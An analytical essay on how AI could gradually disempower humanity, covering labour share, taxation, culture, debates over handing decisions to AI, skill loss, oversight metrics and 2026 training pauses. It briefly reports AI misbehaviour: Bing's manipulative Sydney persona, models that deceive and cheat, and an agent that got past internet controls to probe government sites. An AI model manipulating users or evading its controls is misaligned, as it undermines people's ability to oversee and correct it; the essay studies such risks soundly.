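*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous, and perhaps keep their formal authority, but no longer have a meaningful say in where civilisation goes. The paper calls this loss permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence.

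### Wages and spending

Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American output at around 60 percent and consumer spending's share at around 70 percent. People therefore produce much of the output and buy most of it, and AI could reduce both shares.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods a year and households buy 80 of them. AI then raises output to 1,000 units, while households, now living on dividends and benefits, buy 160. They are twice as rich, but their choices now determine only 16 percent of production. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If data centres also push up the price of electricity fivefold, a household that spends twice as much on electricity gets only 40 percent as much as before. The disempowerment becomes absolute when people can no longer afford necessities.

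Wages may give little warning of this. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified projection, based on work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first, then collapse before AI can do every task. While some tasks still need people, cheap machines can make human work on those tasks more valuable. Once few such tasks are left, too many people compete for them.

People may also stop learning a skill before AI can replace it. A student who expects AI to do accounting in five years has little reason to train as an accountant. Accounting firms will then need AI sooner because they can't find staff.

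### Taxes and votes

Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly's work on how European states formed. Tilly argued that rulers made concessions because they needed their subjects' taxes and military service. Modern governments still depend on people. According to the Congressional Budget Office, the US government raised about 84 percent of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes in fiscal year 2024, and about 11 percent from corporate income tax.

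If AI took over most work, wages would shrink and taxes on them would bring in less. The government might tax AI firms instead and use the money to support people who had lost their jobs. Suppose it considered a safety law that would cut the firms' taxable profits by a tenth. The law would reduce government revenue by 0.5 percent if taxes on these firms supplied 5 percent of it, but by 6 percent if they supplied 60 percent. In the second case, ministers might have to cut the benefits that most voters lived on. People could still vote the government out, but many would have a reason to oppose the law themselves.

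Governments also need police and soldiers who will carry out orders. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. East German security forces had prepared to stop them but held back. A government with automated surveillance and weapons would have less reason to worry that its forces might refuse.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which relies on income such as oil revenue and so has less need of its citizens' taxes. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a "token tax" on AI, makes the same comparison. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The true situation in those two countries illustrates the thesis better, because many of their citizens live comfortably but have little say in government.

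Political scientists disagree about whether oil wealth hinders democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that it tends to. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found in 2011 that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that predate oil wealth may survive it.

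This gives some support to *Position*'s advice to pass the tax early, before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. But a government that taxes AI use earns more when people use more AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar problem with redistribution in general. Redistribution replaces wages with state payments, so people depend even more on the state continuing to listen to them.

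### Culture without human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs a little like living things that compete to spread. Until now, ideas and customs have needed people to pass them on, which limited how harmful they could become. For example, the Shakers, an American religious community, required celibacy and have dwindled from several thousand members to a handful. An idea that AI systems write, recommend and pass to one another could keep spreading even if it ruined the people who believed it.

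An early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, so Sydney became part of the text companies used to train later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in an unrelated model from Meta. Sydney did little harm, but it shows how a pattern that machines reproduce easily can pass from one model to another through human culture.

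*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that the process begins in culture, because that is where people form the values they later use to govern the economy and the state. It says social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. The evidence is less clear. During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one. After three months, the users had seen noticeably different posts, but their political attitudes had not measurably changed. The experiment could not show what would happen if everyone's feed changed for ten years, which is closer to the paper's concern.

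The three systems can correct one another, as when a state regulates a harmful industry, but their influence on one another can also do damage. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape both laws and public attitudes. An AI industry with much more money could do the same, and officials who tried to protect culture from it would need powers over speech that a later government could abuse.

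### Every adviser is right

Making each AI system do what its user wants would not necessarily prevent any of this. Suppose 100 companies can each save 10 by replacing their staff with AI. Each time one does, its former employees spend 12 less, and the loss falls equally on all 100 companies. Replacing its staff gains a company 10 and loses it 0.12, so an honest AI adviser will tell its manager that replacement pays. If all 100 managers take this advice, each company gains 10 but loses 12, and the employees lose their jobs. The advisers could point this out, but no manager could prevent it by keeping her own staff.

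It is also unclear whom an institution's AI should obey. If a tax ministry's system follows the ministry's official aims, the minister may sign decisions she neither made nor understands. If it follows the minister personally, she gains power over the ministry because civil servants can no longer check her by refusing improper orders. The system obeys in both cases, but the public loses influence.

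*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will compete with people using AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. For instance, a columnist who lets a chatbot choose her arguments may write five articles in the time a colleague needs for one. If editors reward output, more of the newspaper will reflect the chatbot's leanings, even though the columnist approved every word. The paper distinguishes this from deference, which it does not treat as a problem in itself because people often have good reason to follow advice.

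### The cost of switching off

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, reach a similar conclusion by looking at how organisations come to depend on AI. At first the systems write emails. Later they run departments and supply chains, and the work becomes so fast and complicated that managers need more AI to keep up. Meanwhile people forget how to do the work themselves. They can still switch the systems off, but they would lose their livelihoods if they did. An army that uses automated defences faces the same problem if its rivals use them too.

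A port could go through these stages without anyone deciding to give up control. In the first year after the port automates its cranes, the old crew can take over again within a day. Ten years later, the crew has retired, the manual controls are gone, and three times as many ships arrive each day as people could unload. The port's director still has the legal right to switch the system off, but doing so would close the port.

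Some evidence suggests that skills fade this quickly. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found growths 28.4 percent of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22.4 percent of the time afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have contributed to the fall.

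Hendrycks and colleagues do not estimate how common such dependence will be, and some organisations guard against it, as airlines do by making pilots practise flying by hand. But Hendrycks and colleagues also tell states that AI weapons, and careful use of AI in military command, are increasingly essential, advice that itself illustrates the pressure they describe.

### Do owners keep control?

One objection is that people will still own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if they did earn wages, companies could copy them until pay fell to the cost of running them, or governments could tax those wages. Owners could also have AI invest for them. The notes therefore conclude that power will probably end up with a few people,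 and put this at about ten times as likely as everyone losing power while AI remains aligned.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that ownership may not be enough. They cite Beren Millidge's example of English landowners, who began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the entrepreneurs were also people, so the example is better evidence that wealth can move between owners than that owners can lose to machines.

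Legal power can also become a formality. British officials collect taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say in how the government spends them. English kings lost their power partly by force. Parliament's side executed one in 1649, and another fled in 1688 after his opponents invited a foreign prince to invade. A similar transfer of power to AI would look more like a takeover than a gradual loss.

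The objection seems strong when applied to the few dozen people who might run the leading companies and governments, because they could see the danger, ask honest AI for advice and negotiate with one another. It is much weaker for a clerk with no shares, who would lose her influence whether it went to a machine or a billionaire.

Retired people seem to offer a more hopeful precedent, because they can keep political influence for decades after their employers stop needing them. Many own property, and politicians are often afraid to cut their pensions. In the 2020 American election, 76 percent of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51 percent of those aged 18 to 24.

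But retired people live among workers who pay taxes and expect to retire, so those workers have their own reasons to protect pensions. No country has tried retiring almost everyone at once. The precedent suggests that voting rights and savings can protect people for a while, but it doesn't show whether they would if hardly any voters worked.

### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios leave out the ways societies respond to technology. He finds that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes things worse but almost none that would slow the process. He expects conflict between groups whose living depends on AI and groups it has pushed aside, and different results in Europe, China and the United States because their institutions differ. Fear of very capable AI could change the course of its development before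 anyone builds it, which he calls a "social singularity".

Jedlička gives examples of workers resisting new technology. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios could use it.

These cases support his claim that people will resist, but they also fit Kulveit and colleagues' explanation of when resistance works. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The screenwriters won because the studios could not make enough new programmes without them. If that is the main reason they won, workers have the most power to set terms while employers still need them, and a movement that forms only after mass unemployment may be too late.

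Jedlička accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, and they suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue. They warn that such measures cost money. If only some countries adopt them, the strongest economies may be the ones where people have the least influence.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the slow pace is reassuring because it would give people time to understand the problem and use AI to help solve it. It also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, but that is a separate question from whether people can lose control without choosing to. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is less optimistic about the time available. It warns that people might not notice small losses of control until they have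 already given up their authority, and that researchers still lack a formal definition of what to look for.

### What the signs show

Labour's share of income is the easiest sign to track. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics initially estimated it at 53.8 percent of output in nonfarm businesses for the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. This series covers less of the economy than the one Kulveit and colleagues used for their 60 percent figure, so the difference between the two figures does not show a decline.

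The decline is consistent with the thesis but is weak evidence about AI, because it began long before companies had chatbots. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman reported in 2014 that labour's share had been falling in most countries since the early 1980s, partly because computers and other equipment had become cheaper. A much faster fall in the industries that use AI most would be better evidence. A steady share would not rule the thesis out, since wages may hold up until shortly before they collapse.

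Kulveit and colleagues also want to know what share of major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised. No statistical agency appears to publish either figure for a whole economy. Anthropic has an index of how much of its own research Claude leads, but the index covers only one unusual company.

Governments could collect such data. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires large online platforms to report their decisions to remove or restrict posts and state whether they used automation. A similar rule for loans, hiring or benefits could show how many decisions no person had looked at, provided it also required a record of whether a reviewer ever changed the result.

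Passing laws that AI firms oppose would show that voters and politicians still have power over those firms, and the record so far is mixed. California's governor vetoed a safety bill in 2024 that OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year restriction on state AI laws from a budget bill, although much of the industry had supported the restriction.

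Neither vote tests the thesis very well, because the American government still gets most of its revenue from taxes on people's incomes. If a country that relied on AI firms for half its revenue passed a law that cost those firms a lot of money, that would be strong evidence that voters can keep their influence after the state stops needing their work.

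## Should people hand decisions to AI that decides better?

Voters might also give up their influence on purpose. If an AI system reliably made better decisions than people, insisting on human decisions would do harm, and some people who build AI expect humanity to hand over much of its authority for that reason. Others find this intolerable, however good the decisions. In November 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies argued publicly about this, though they often meant different things by "handover".

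### Tasks, decisions and authority

A county could use AI in its ambulance service in three ways, only the last of which transfers authority for good. It could give a system the task of calculating the fastest route to each address. It could let the system decide which ambulance answers which call, while dispatchers can overrule it and the county council can stop using it. Or the council could give the system permanent control of the emergency budget, with nobody entitled to overrule or replace it.

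When people hand decisions to AI, their control depends most on whether they can end the arrangement. They may be able to end it even when they can't undo the decisions made under it. If an AI dispatcher sends an ambulance to the wrong house, the patient may die, but a council can go back to human dispatchers the next day. An arrangement can also be hard to end even when the decisions made under it are easy to change. In 2008, in a deal that did not involve AI, Chicago leased its parking meters to private investors for 75 years. Parking fees are easy to change, but the city must live with the lease until 2083 or pay heavily to escape it.

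### The case for handing over

The argument for handing decisions to AI is strongest for driving. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024. If self-driving cars halved that number, insisting on human drivers would lead to almost 20,000 more deaths a year, including pedestrians and passengers who had no say in who was driving. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argued in 2017 that once driverless cars are safer than people, human drivers are like drunk robots and the law should ban them from the road.

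Waiting for near-perfect machines could also lead to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND compared allowing self-driving cars when they are 10 percent safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in most of the scenarios they modelled.

The evidence on the safety of driverless taxis is good, though much of it comes from the industry. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless taxis with human driving in the same cities. They reported in 2025 that the taxis had 85 percent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury. The distance was too short to measure deaths, because human drivers would have caused fewer than one over the same distance at the average American rate.

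Keeping a person in charge of every decision can make results worse. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the people, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone.

But even a complete ban on human driving would leave a lot of control with people. Passengers would still choose where to go, regulators would still read the crash reports, and the legislature could repeal the ban. The driving example therefore supports delegating decisions, and perhaps even requiring it, but not giving up authority for good.

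### Medicine, defence and government

Driving suits machines partly because nearly everyone agrees on what a good journey is, and partly because there are so many trips that regulators can soon tell if the cars are getting worse. Some medical work is similar. If software finds more tumours on scans than doctors do, with no more false alarms, few patients will insist on having a doctor read them.

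Choosing a medical treatment depends on the patient's preferences as well as on accurate predictions. Freddie Hamdy and colleagues followed 1,643 men with early prostate cancer for about 15 years and reported in 2023 that roughly 3 percent had died of it, whichever treatment they received. The cancer spread in 9.4 percent of the men whose doctors monitored them and 4.7 percent of those assigned to surgery, but surgery left more men incontinent. Even if an AI could predict these outcomes perfectly for a particular man, its predictions wouldn't determine which outcome he would rather live with. He could use them to make the choice himself.

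In defence, the case for handing decisions to AI relies on speed, since a person may be too slow to stop an incoming missile. But wars are rare and enemies adapt, so no army can collect evidence as good as Waymo's. Keeping a person nominally in control doesn't help much. In 2003 an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile, and the crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen.

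Government is the hardest case. An AI system might forecast the effects of a carbon tax better than any ministry, but better forecasts won't settle disagreements about how many lost jobs a given cut in emissions is worth. Unlike a car company, which cannot abolish its regulator, a government also writes the rules for the elections, courts and press that people use to correct it.

### What Axios reported and Amodei denied

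Madison Mills's *Scoop* (Axios, 25 November 2026) reported that people at Anthropic commonly think humanity should let superintelligent AI make some of its decisions. Its sources are unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Elsewhere the article makes the weaker claim that this is a consensus among "some employees", and it doesn't estimate how many. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

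Mills also quoted or described earlier remarks by Amodei:

- In a February 2026 interview with *The New York Times*, he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI.
- He told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first.
- In November 2024 he said that AI systems would lead research groups and give orders to humans or other AI systems.
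- In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using values derived from humans.

Only the first of these clearly recommends giving decisions to AI. The second is conditional, the third is a prediction, and the fourth is speculation about one possible future. Mills also thinks people will want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions.

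Amodei answered the same day in a post on X, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Being Against Handoverism*. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will to AI. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Even if they were right, he argued, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He thought the same argument applied "word for word" to government by AI.

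He distinguished this from automating work, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He thought such automation could save many lives, but that society might want to limit how independently AI builds its successors, slow some deployments to protect jobs, and be cautious about alignment research done by AI. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI* (2026) adds that he wanted governments, society, companies and individuals to share these choices.

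The distinction is useful but doesn't settle every case. Software that ranks applications for housing benefit does a task from start to finish and also helps govern the applicants. The February remark fits the distinction easily if Amodei had cars and medical devices in mind. The AI-run economy fits less well, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address those earlier remarks in his post.

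It is also unclear what democratic control would involve. According to Obsolete, when CBS asked Amodei in September whether he would give the technology to the government, he first said yes, to the right combination of governments, then spoke of joint oversight by democracies. In February, he had said that legislatures might one day contribute to Claude's constitution, but that he wouldn't arrange this yet because they are so slow.

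Commentators disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz found it consistent with everything else Amodei had said in public. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) calls support for handover a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and says other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Jan Leike, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, has rejected handover under his own name. His statement is stronger evidence of his own view than an anonymous one would be, but it cannot show what his colleagues think.

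### Rivals and their interests

Amodei's competitors had been speaking publicly against handover all month. Sam Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", as Castro reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He also said that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all their agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch". Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that people should not accept a handover of society to AI.

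Elon Musk's position is more a prediction than a recommendation. He expects superintelligence to leave people "like pet Labradors", but he supports technology that would connect brains to computers so that people can keep up. He reposted Amodei's denial with the comment "Interesting".

All of them have money at stake. Anthropic had listed its shares the week before the denial, and on the day of the denial they fell below their listing-day price, according to Mills's second article, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). A reputation for wanting machines to rule could drive away Anthropic's customers and invite regulation. OpenAI and Meta sell competing systems and gain if Anthropic gets that reputation. Musk owns an AI company and Neuralink, which makes brain implants, so he could profit from both the danger he predicts and the remedy he suggests.

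Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building their products any differently. According to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business and also competes with those rivals, sided with him against the slogans. The accusation has some force because OpenAI is trying to build an automated AI researcher by 2028. However, five days after the accusation, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people.

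Altman's language has changed. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026) cites a 2017 blog post in which he wrote that people could either fade into an evolutionary side branch or find a successful way to merge with machines. In May 2026 he said OpenAI wanted to build tools that "augment and elevate people".

### The silent consensus

In a Harvard lecture on 22 October, Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, named the position he opposes. OpenAI published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), noting that the views are his own. He asks readers to imagine a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and invest its money better than any rival's human staff, even when those staff use AI. If its managers only slow it down, they have a strong incentive to stop managing. If this happened throughout the economy, people would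 lose their primacy, and markets might serve the demands of machines.

People might live very well after handing decisions to AI, if the AI cared about them. Ball objects that people would no longer be in charge. He writes in *These Parchment Barriers* that no amount of discovery or economic growth would be worth the loss of long-run individual autonomy.

The word "consensus" covers people who want this outcome and people who merely expect it. Ball told Mills that the view was extremely common in AI safety circles, but that people "don't always think it's good." Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI company who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule permanently. He told her he would have preferred a different outcome, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived, and he feared extinction more. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30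 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover. Such figures are hard to interpret unless they separate people who support handover from people who are resigned to it.

Ball's remedies have their own problems. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* (2026), a hostile account of the lecture, reports that he suggested restricting information about AI to a trusted few, perhaps nationalising the industry, and relying more on agreements and incentives than on direct regulation. The article objects that this could give OpenAI and a few other companies a monopoly. Ball himself calls concentration of power the most serious long-term risk, so he needs a way to restrain the trusted few. He also has an interest in the answer because his job at OpenAI includes shaping the company's policy on frontier AI, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's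 heading to OpenAI* (2026).

Mowshowitz thinks nobody has a good plan for keeping control of superintelligence, and that every alternative to handing control to AI is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, is more hopeful that people could use AI to monitor other AI and keep trustworthy systems ahead of dangerous ones. But Mowshowitz points out that even this plan would need a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

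### Does knowing better give a right to rule?

The philosopher David Estlund examined the same problem with human experts in *Democratic Authority* (2008). Advocates of rule by experts argue that some political decisions are better than others, that a few people know which, and that those few should therefore rule. Estlund is willing to grant the first two claims but rejects the inference to the third, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. For example, a bystander may know that a defendant acquitted by a jury is guilty, but she has no right to lock him up.

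Estlund objects to rule by experts because he thinks political power needs a justification that every reasonable person could accept. People can reasonably disagree about who the experts are, and an educated elite may have biases that nobody has noticed. AI might weaken part of this objection, because a long public record of accurate forecasts is harder to dispute than a university degree. But the record would show only that the system forecasts well, and its developers could have passed on biases that forecasts don't reveal.

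Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) offers a better argument for handing decisions to AI. Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if people who obey it do what they have reason to do more successfully than they would by relying on their own judgement. By that standard, a patient may well have reason to obey software that sets insulin doses. But Raz applies the standard to one area at a time, so being good at setting insulin doses would not give the software authority over the patient's taxes. He also thinks that in some parts of life, deciding for oneself matters more than deciding correctly.

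If people voted for permanent rule by AI, their consent would answer some of Estlund's objection, but their children would not have consented. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to abolish it. A country that voted to end all later votes would likewise be using its freedom to abolish it.

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher extended Estlund's argument to algorithms. He worried less about secrecy than about opacity. Even when officials publish everything about a system, people may not be able to follow how it reaches its decisions, and then they can't take much part in those decisions or challenge them effectively.

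Danaher considers two responses and is pessimistic about both. Resisting the algorithms would mean giving up real benefits, as the driving example shows. Accommodating them, by making the systems easier to inspect or by improving people's own abilities, may not keep up as the systems become more complex. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks formal democratic control is enough. His argument is weaker where people can judge the results without understanding the method. For example, crash investigators can find out whether an aircraft's autopilot is safe, even though few passengers know how it works.

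### Can people take the work back?

People who delegate a decision can lose the skill they would need to take it back. One piece of evidence is a Polish study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, in which doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found fewer growths after their clinics had introduced it than before.

The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone probably does not explain it, but the true effect could be small.

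Other changes at the clinics might explain the drop. Doctors were much busier in the later period, when they performed another 734 examinations with AI, for a total of 1,382. They found growths in 25.3 percent of the AI-assisted examinations, also below the 28.4 percent before AI arrived. Either the doctors lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or the patients or working conditions had changed. The study also can't show whether the doctors would have recovered with practice.

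Without regular practice, some skills seem to last longer than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and fly by hand fairly well, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and noticing failed instruments. If other professions are similar, a drill that checks only whether staff can operate the old equipment will miss the more important decline in their ability to follow a situation and decide what to do.

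Keeping people in practice can itself lead to deaths. Suppose AI dispatch saves the county 20 lives a year, and having people handle every tenth shift gives up two of them. Suppose also that the system will one day fail for weeks, and that practised dispatchers would then save 50 people whom unpractised ones would lose. Practice saves an average of five lives a year if such a failure happens once in ten years, which is more than the two it gives up, but only one if it happens once in 50 years. Even then, the council might keep staff in practice, because otherwise it could not refuse a supplier that doubled its price.

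### Conditions for staying in control

Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, thinks people could lose control without noticing, because each decision to delegate makes sense on its own. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, he suggests tracking how often people overrule AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decisions it handles.

If dispatchers overrule one in a hundred of an AI system's recommendations, the system may be excellent or the dispatchers may have stopped paying attention. The service could find out by planting errors in the recommendations. Dispatchers who catch 17 out of 20 are still checking the system, while those who catch three have become what CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) calls thoughtless "approvers".

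Boudreaux also warns of agenda control, in which people still make the decision but AI chooses which options they see. The council therefore needs some information that doesn't pass through the system, such as hospital records of how patients fared, and advisers who can propose options the system left out. The council also has to set the system's aim itself, since choosing between faster average response times and equal service for remote villages is political. Families need to be able to complain to a person with the power to change the rules.

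These safeguards suit decisions whose harm is limited and shows up quickly. They work less well for a decision that could start a war or rewrite an election law, because people might not be able to correct a mistake. For such decisions, people can ask AI for advice but should make the decision themselves, with enough time to reject the advice.

People also have to be able to end the arrangement. The council could let the contract lapse every three years unless it votes to renew, and run the service with human dispatchers for a month before each vote. It could choose a quiet month and keep the AI ready to step in. If the service couldn't get through even that month safely, the council would have no real choice about renewing, and should rebuild its staff before it gives the system anything else to decide.

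## What have people done to steer AI, and has it worked?

A county that runs its ambulances by hand for a month loses some speed but keeps its choice open. Scientists and governments have made larger sacrifices to restrain earlier technologies, and in 2026 AI companies began to make some too. To judge whether such efforts show human control, we need to know what people did differently because of them, and whether they kept doing it once it required large sacrifices.

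### Genes and clones

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. Researchers appear to have kept to the moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with precautions matched to the risk. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and bacteria less able to survive outside them.

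In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) made the precautions mandatory for the American research it funded. When a San Francisco laboratory used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified, its scientists destroyed the material and started again. The NIH relaxed the rules from 1979, as the feared accidents failed to happen, and in 1982 American regulators approved insulin made by engineered bacteria. The scientists had delayed their work by a few months, or a few years for the riskiest experiments, but they still got the technology, so they controlled its pace and safety much more than its direction.

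Human cloning is a better example of a change in direction. After Scottish scientists announced Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of babies. The United States never passed a federal ban, though President Clinton withheld federal money. Nearly 30 years later, nobody has produced a verified human clone, although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. They transferred 79 embryos to get two healthy animals, a success rate few parents or doctors would accept.

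Both technologies were easier to restrain than AI. Most of Berg's colleagues lived on public grants, and no company yet sold anything made with their technique. A cloned child would have no commercial use for decades, as Barnett and colleagues point out, whereas a coding model can earn money on the day of its release. But AI should be easier to restrain in one respect, because training a leading model takes a huge data centre and chips that only a handful of manufacturers make, while a gene-splicing laboratory fits into a room.

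### Letters and pauses

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training any AI system more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed its open letter, but none of the leading developers stopped. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling strong models by studying the weak ones they had. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two would be far more useful now, because today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, and researchers can study how to stop them.

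In July 2026, 1,134 staff at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed the next big letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, counts it among the forerunners of OpenAI's later proposal. The signatories could not set a training schedule, but their employers would struggle to train a model without them. Amodei describes using this kind of pressure. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

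The first real pauses came after the break-in at Hugging Face. For two weeks in August, OpenAI stopped the reinforcement learning (training by reward) meant for its next products. It delayed its largest such run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had stopped its outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

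OpenAI stopped again in late September, this time more broadly, after an agent got past its internet controls. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, reported that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

It is unclear when the September pause ended, or whether it has ended completely. On 30 November OpenAI described it in the past tense but did not say when work restarted. Scores that OpenAI published on 22 November include GPT-6.2 and a newer internal model, which suggests that development continued. However, OpenAI may have done the basic training of both models before September.

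OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" but has not put a figure on it. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and moved the engineers to securing its systems.

Anthropic's delay is easier to measure. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved the start of basic training from November to January, and that Amodei denied that an incident had prompted the change. The company used the time to build isolated computing clusters for its most sensitive models and to replace outside software with its own. It also says it has fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems.

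Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He puts the American lead over China at six to twelve months, so the delay uses up 12 to 23 percent of it. Anthropic accepted that loss without knowing whether any rival would do the same.

None of these pauses stopped companies from releasing new products. In early November The Tribune relayed a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had kept releasing advanced models after calling for restraint. Anthropic, for example, launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei published his September essay. He had written that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, so the launch did not break a promise. But Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out a sentence in Anthropic's share prospectus that seems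 to narrow the promise further. The company told investors that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

### Inspectors who live in

Anyone outside these companies has to take most of this on trust. Amodei's September essay began with that problem. His plan has three steps, and he committed Anthropic to the first without waiting for others:

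1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

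The second step is legally difficult because American competition law forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, even if they mean well. Amodei therefore says companies would need government support for some kinds of coordination.

He took the first step from banking, where government supervisors work inside the largest banks. The idea is attractive because supervisors can demand information by law, but it can fail if they don't notice what is missing. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its London office, although dozens of federal examiners worked at the bank. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had left the office's results out of its routine reports and that the examiners hadn't noticed.

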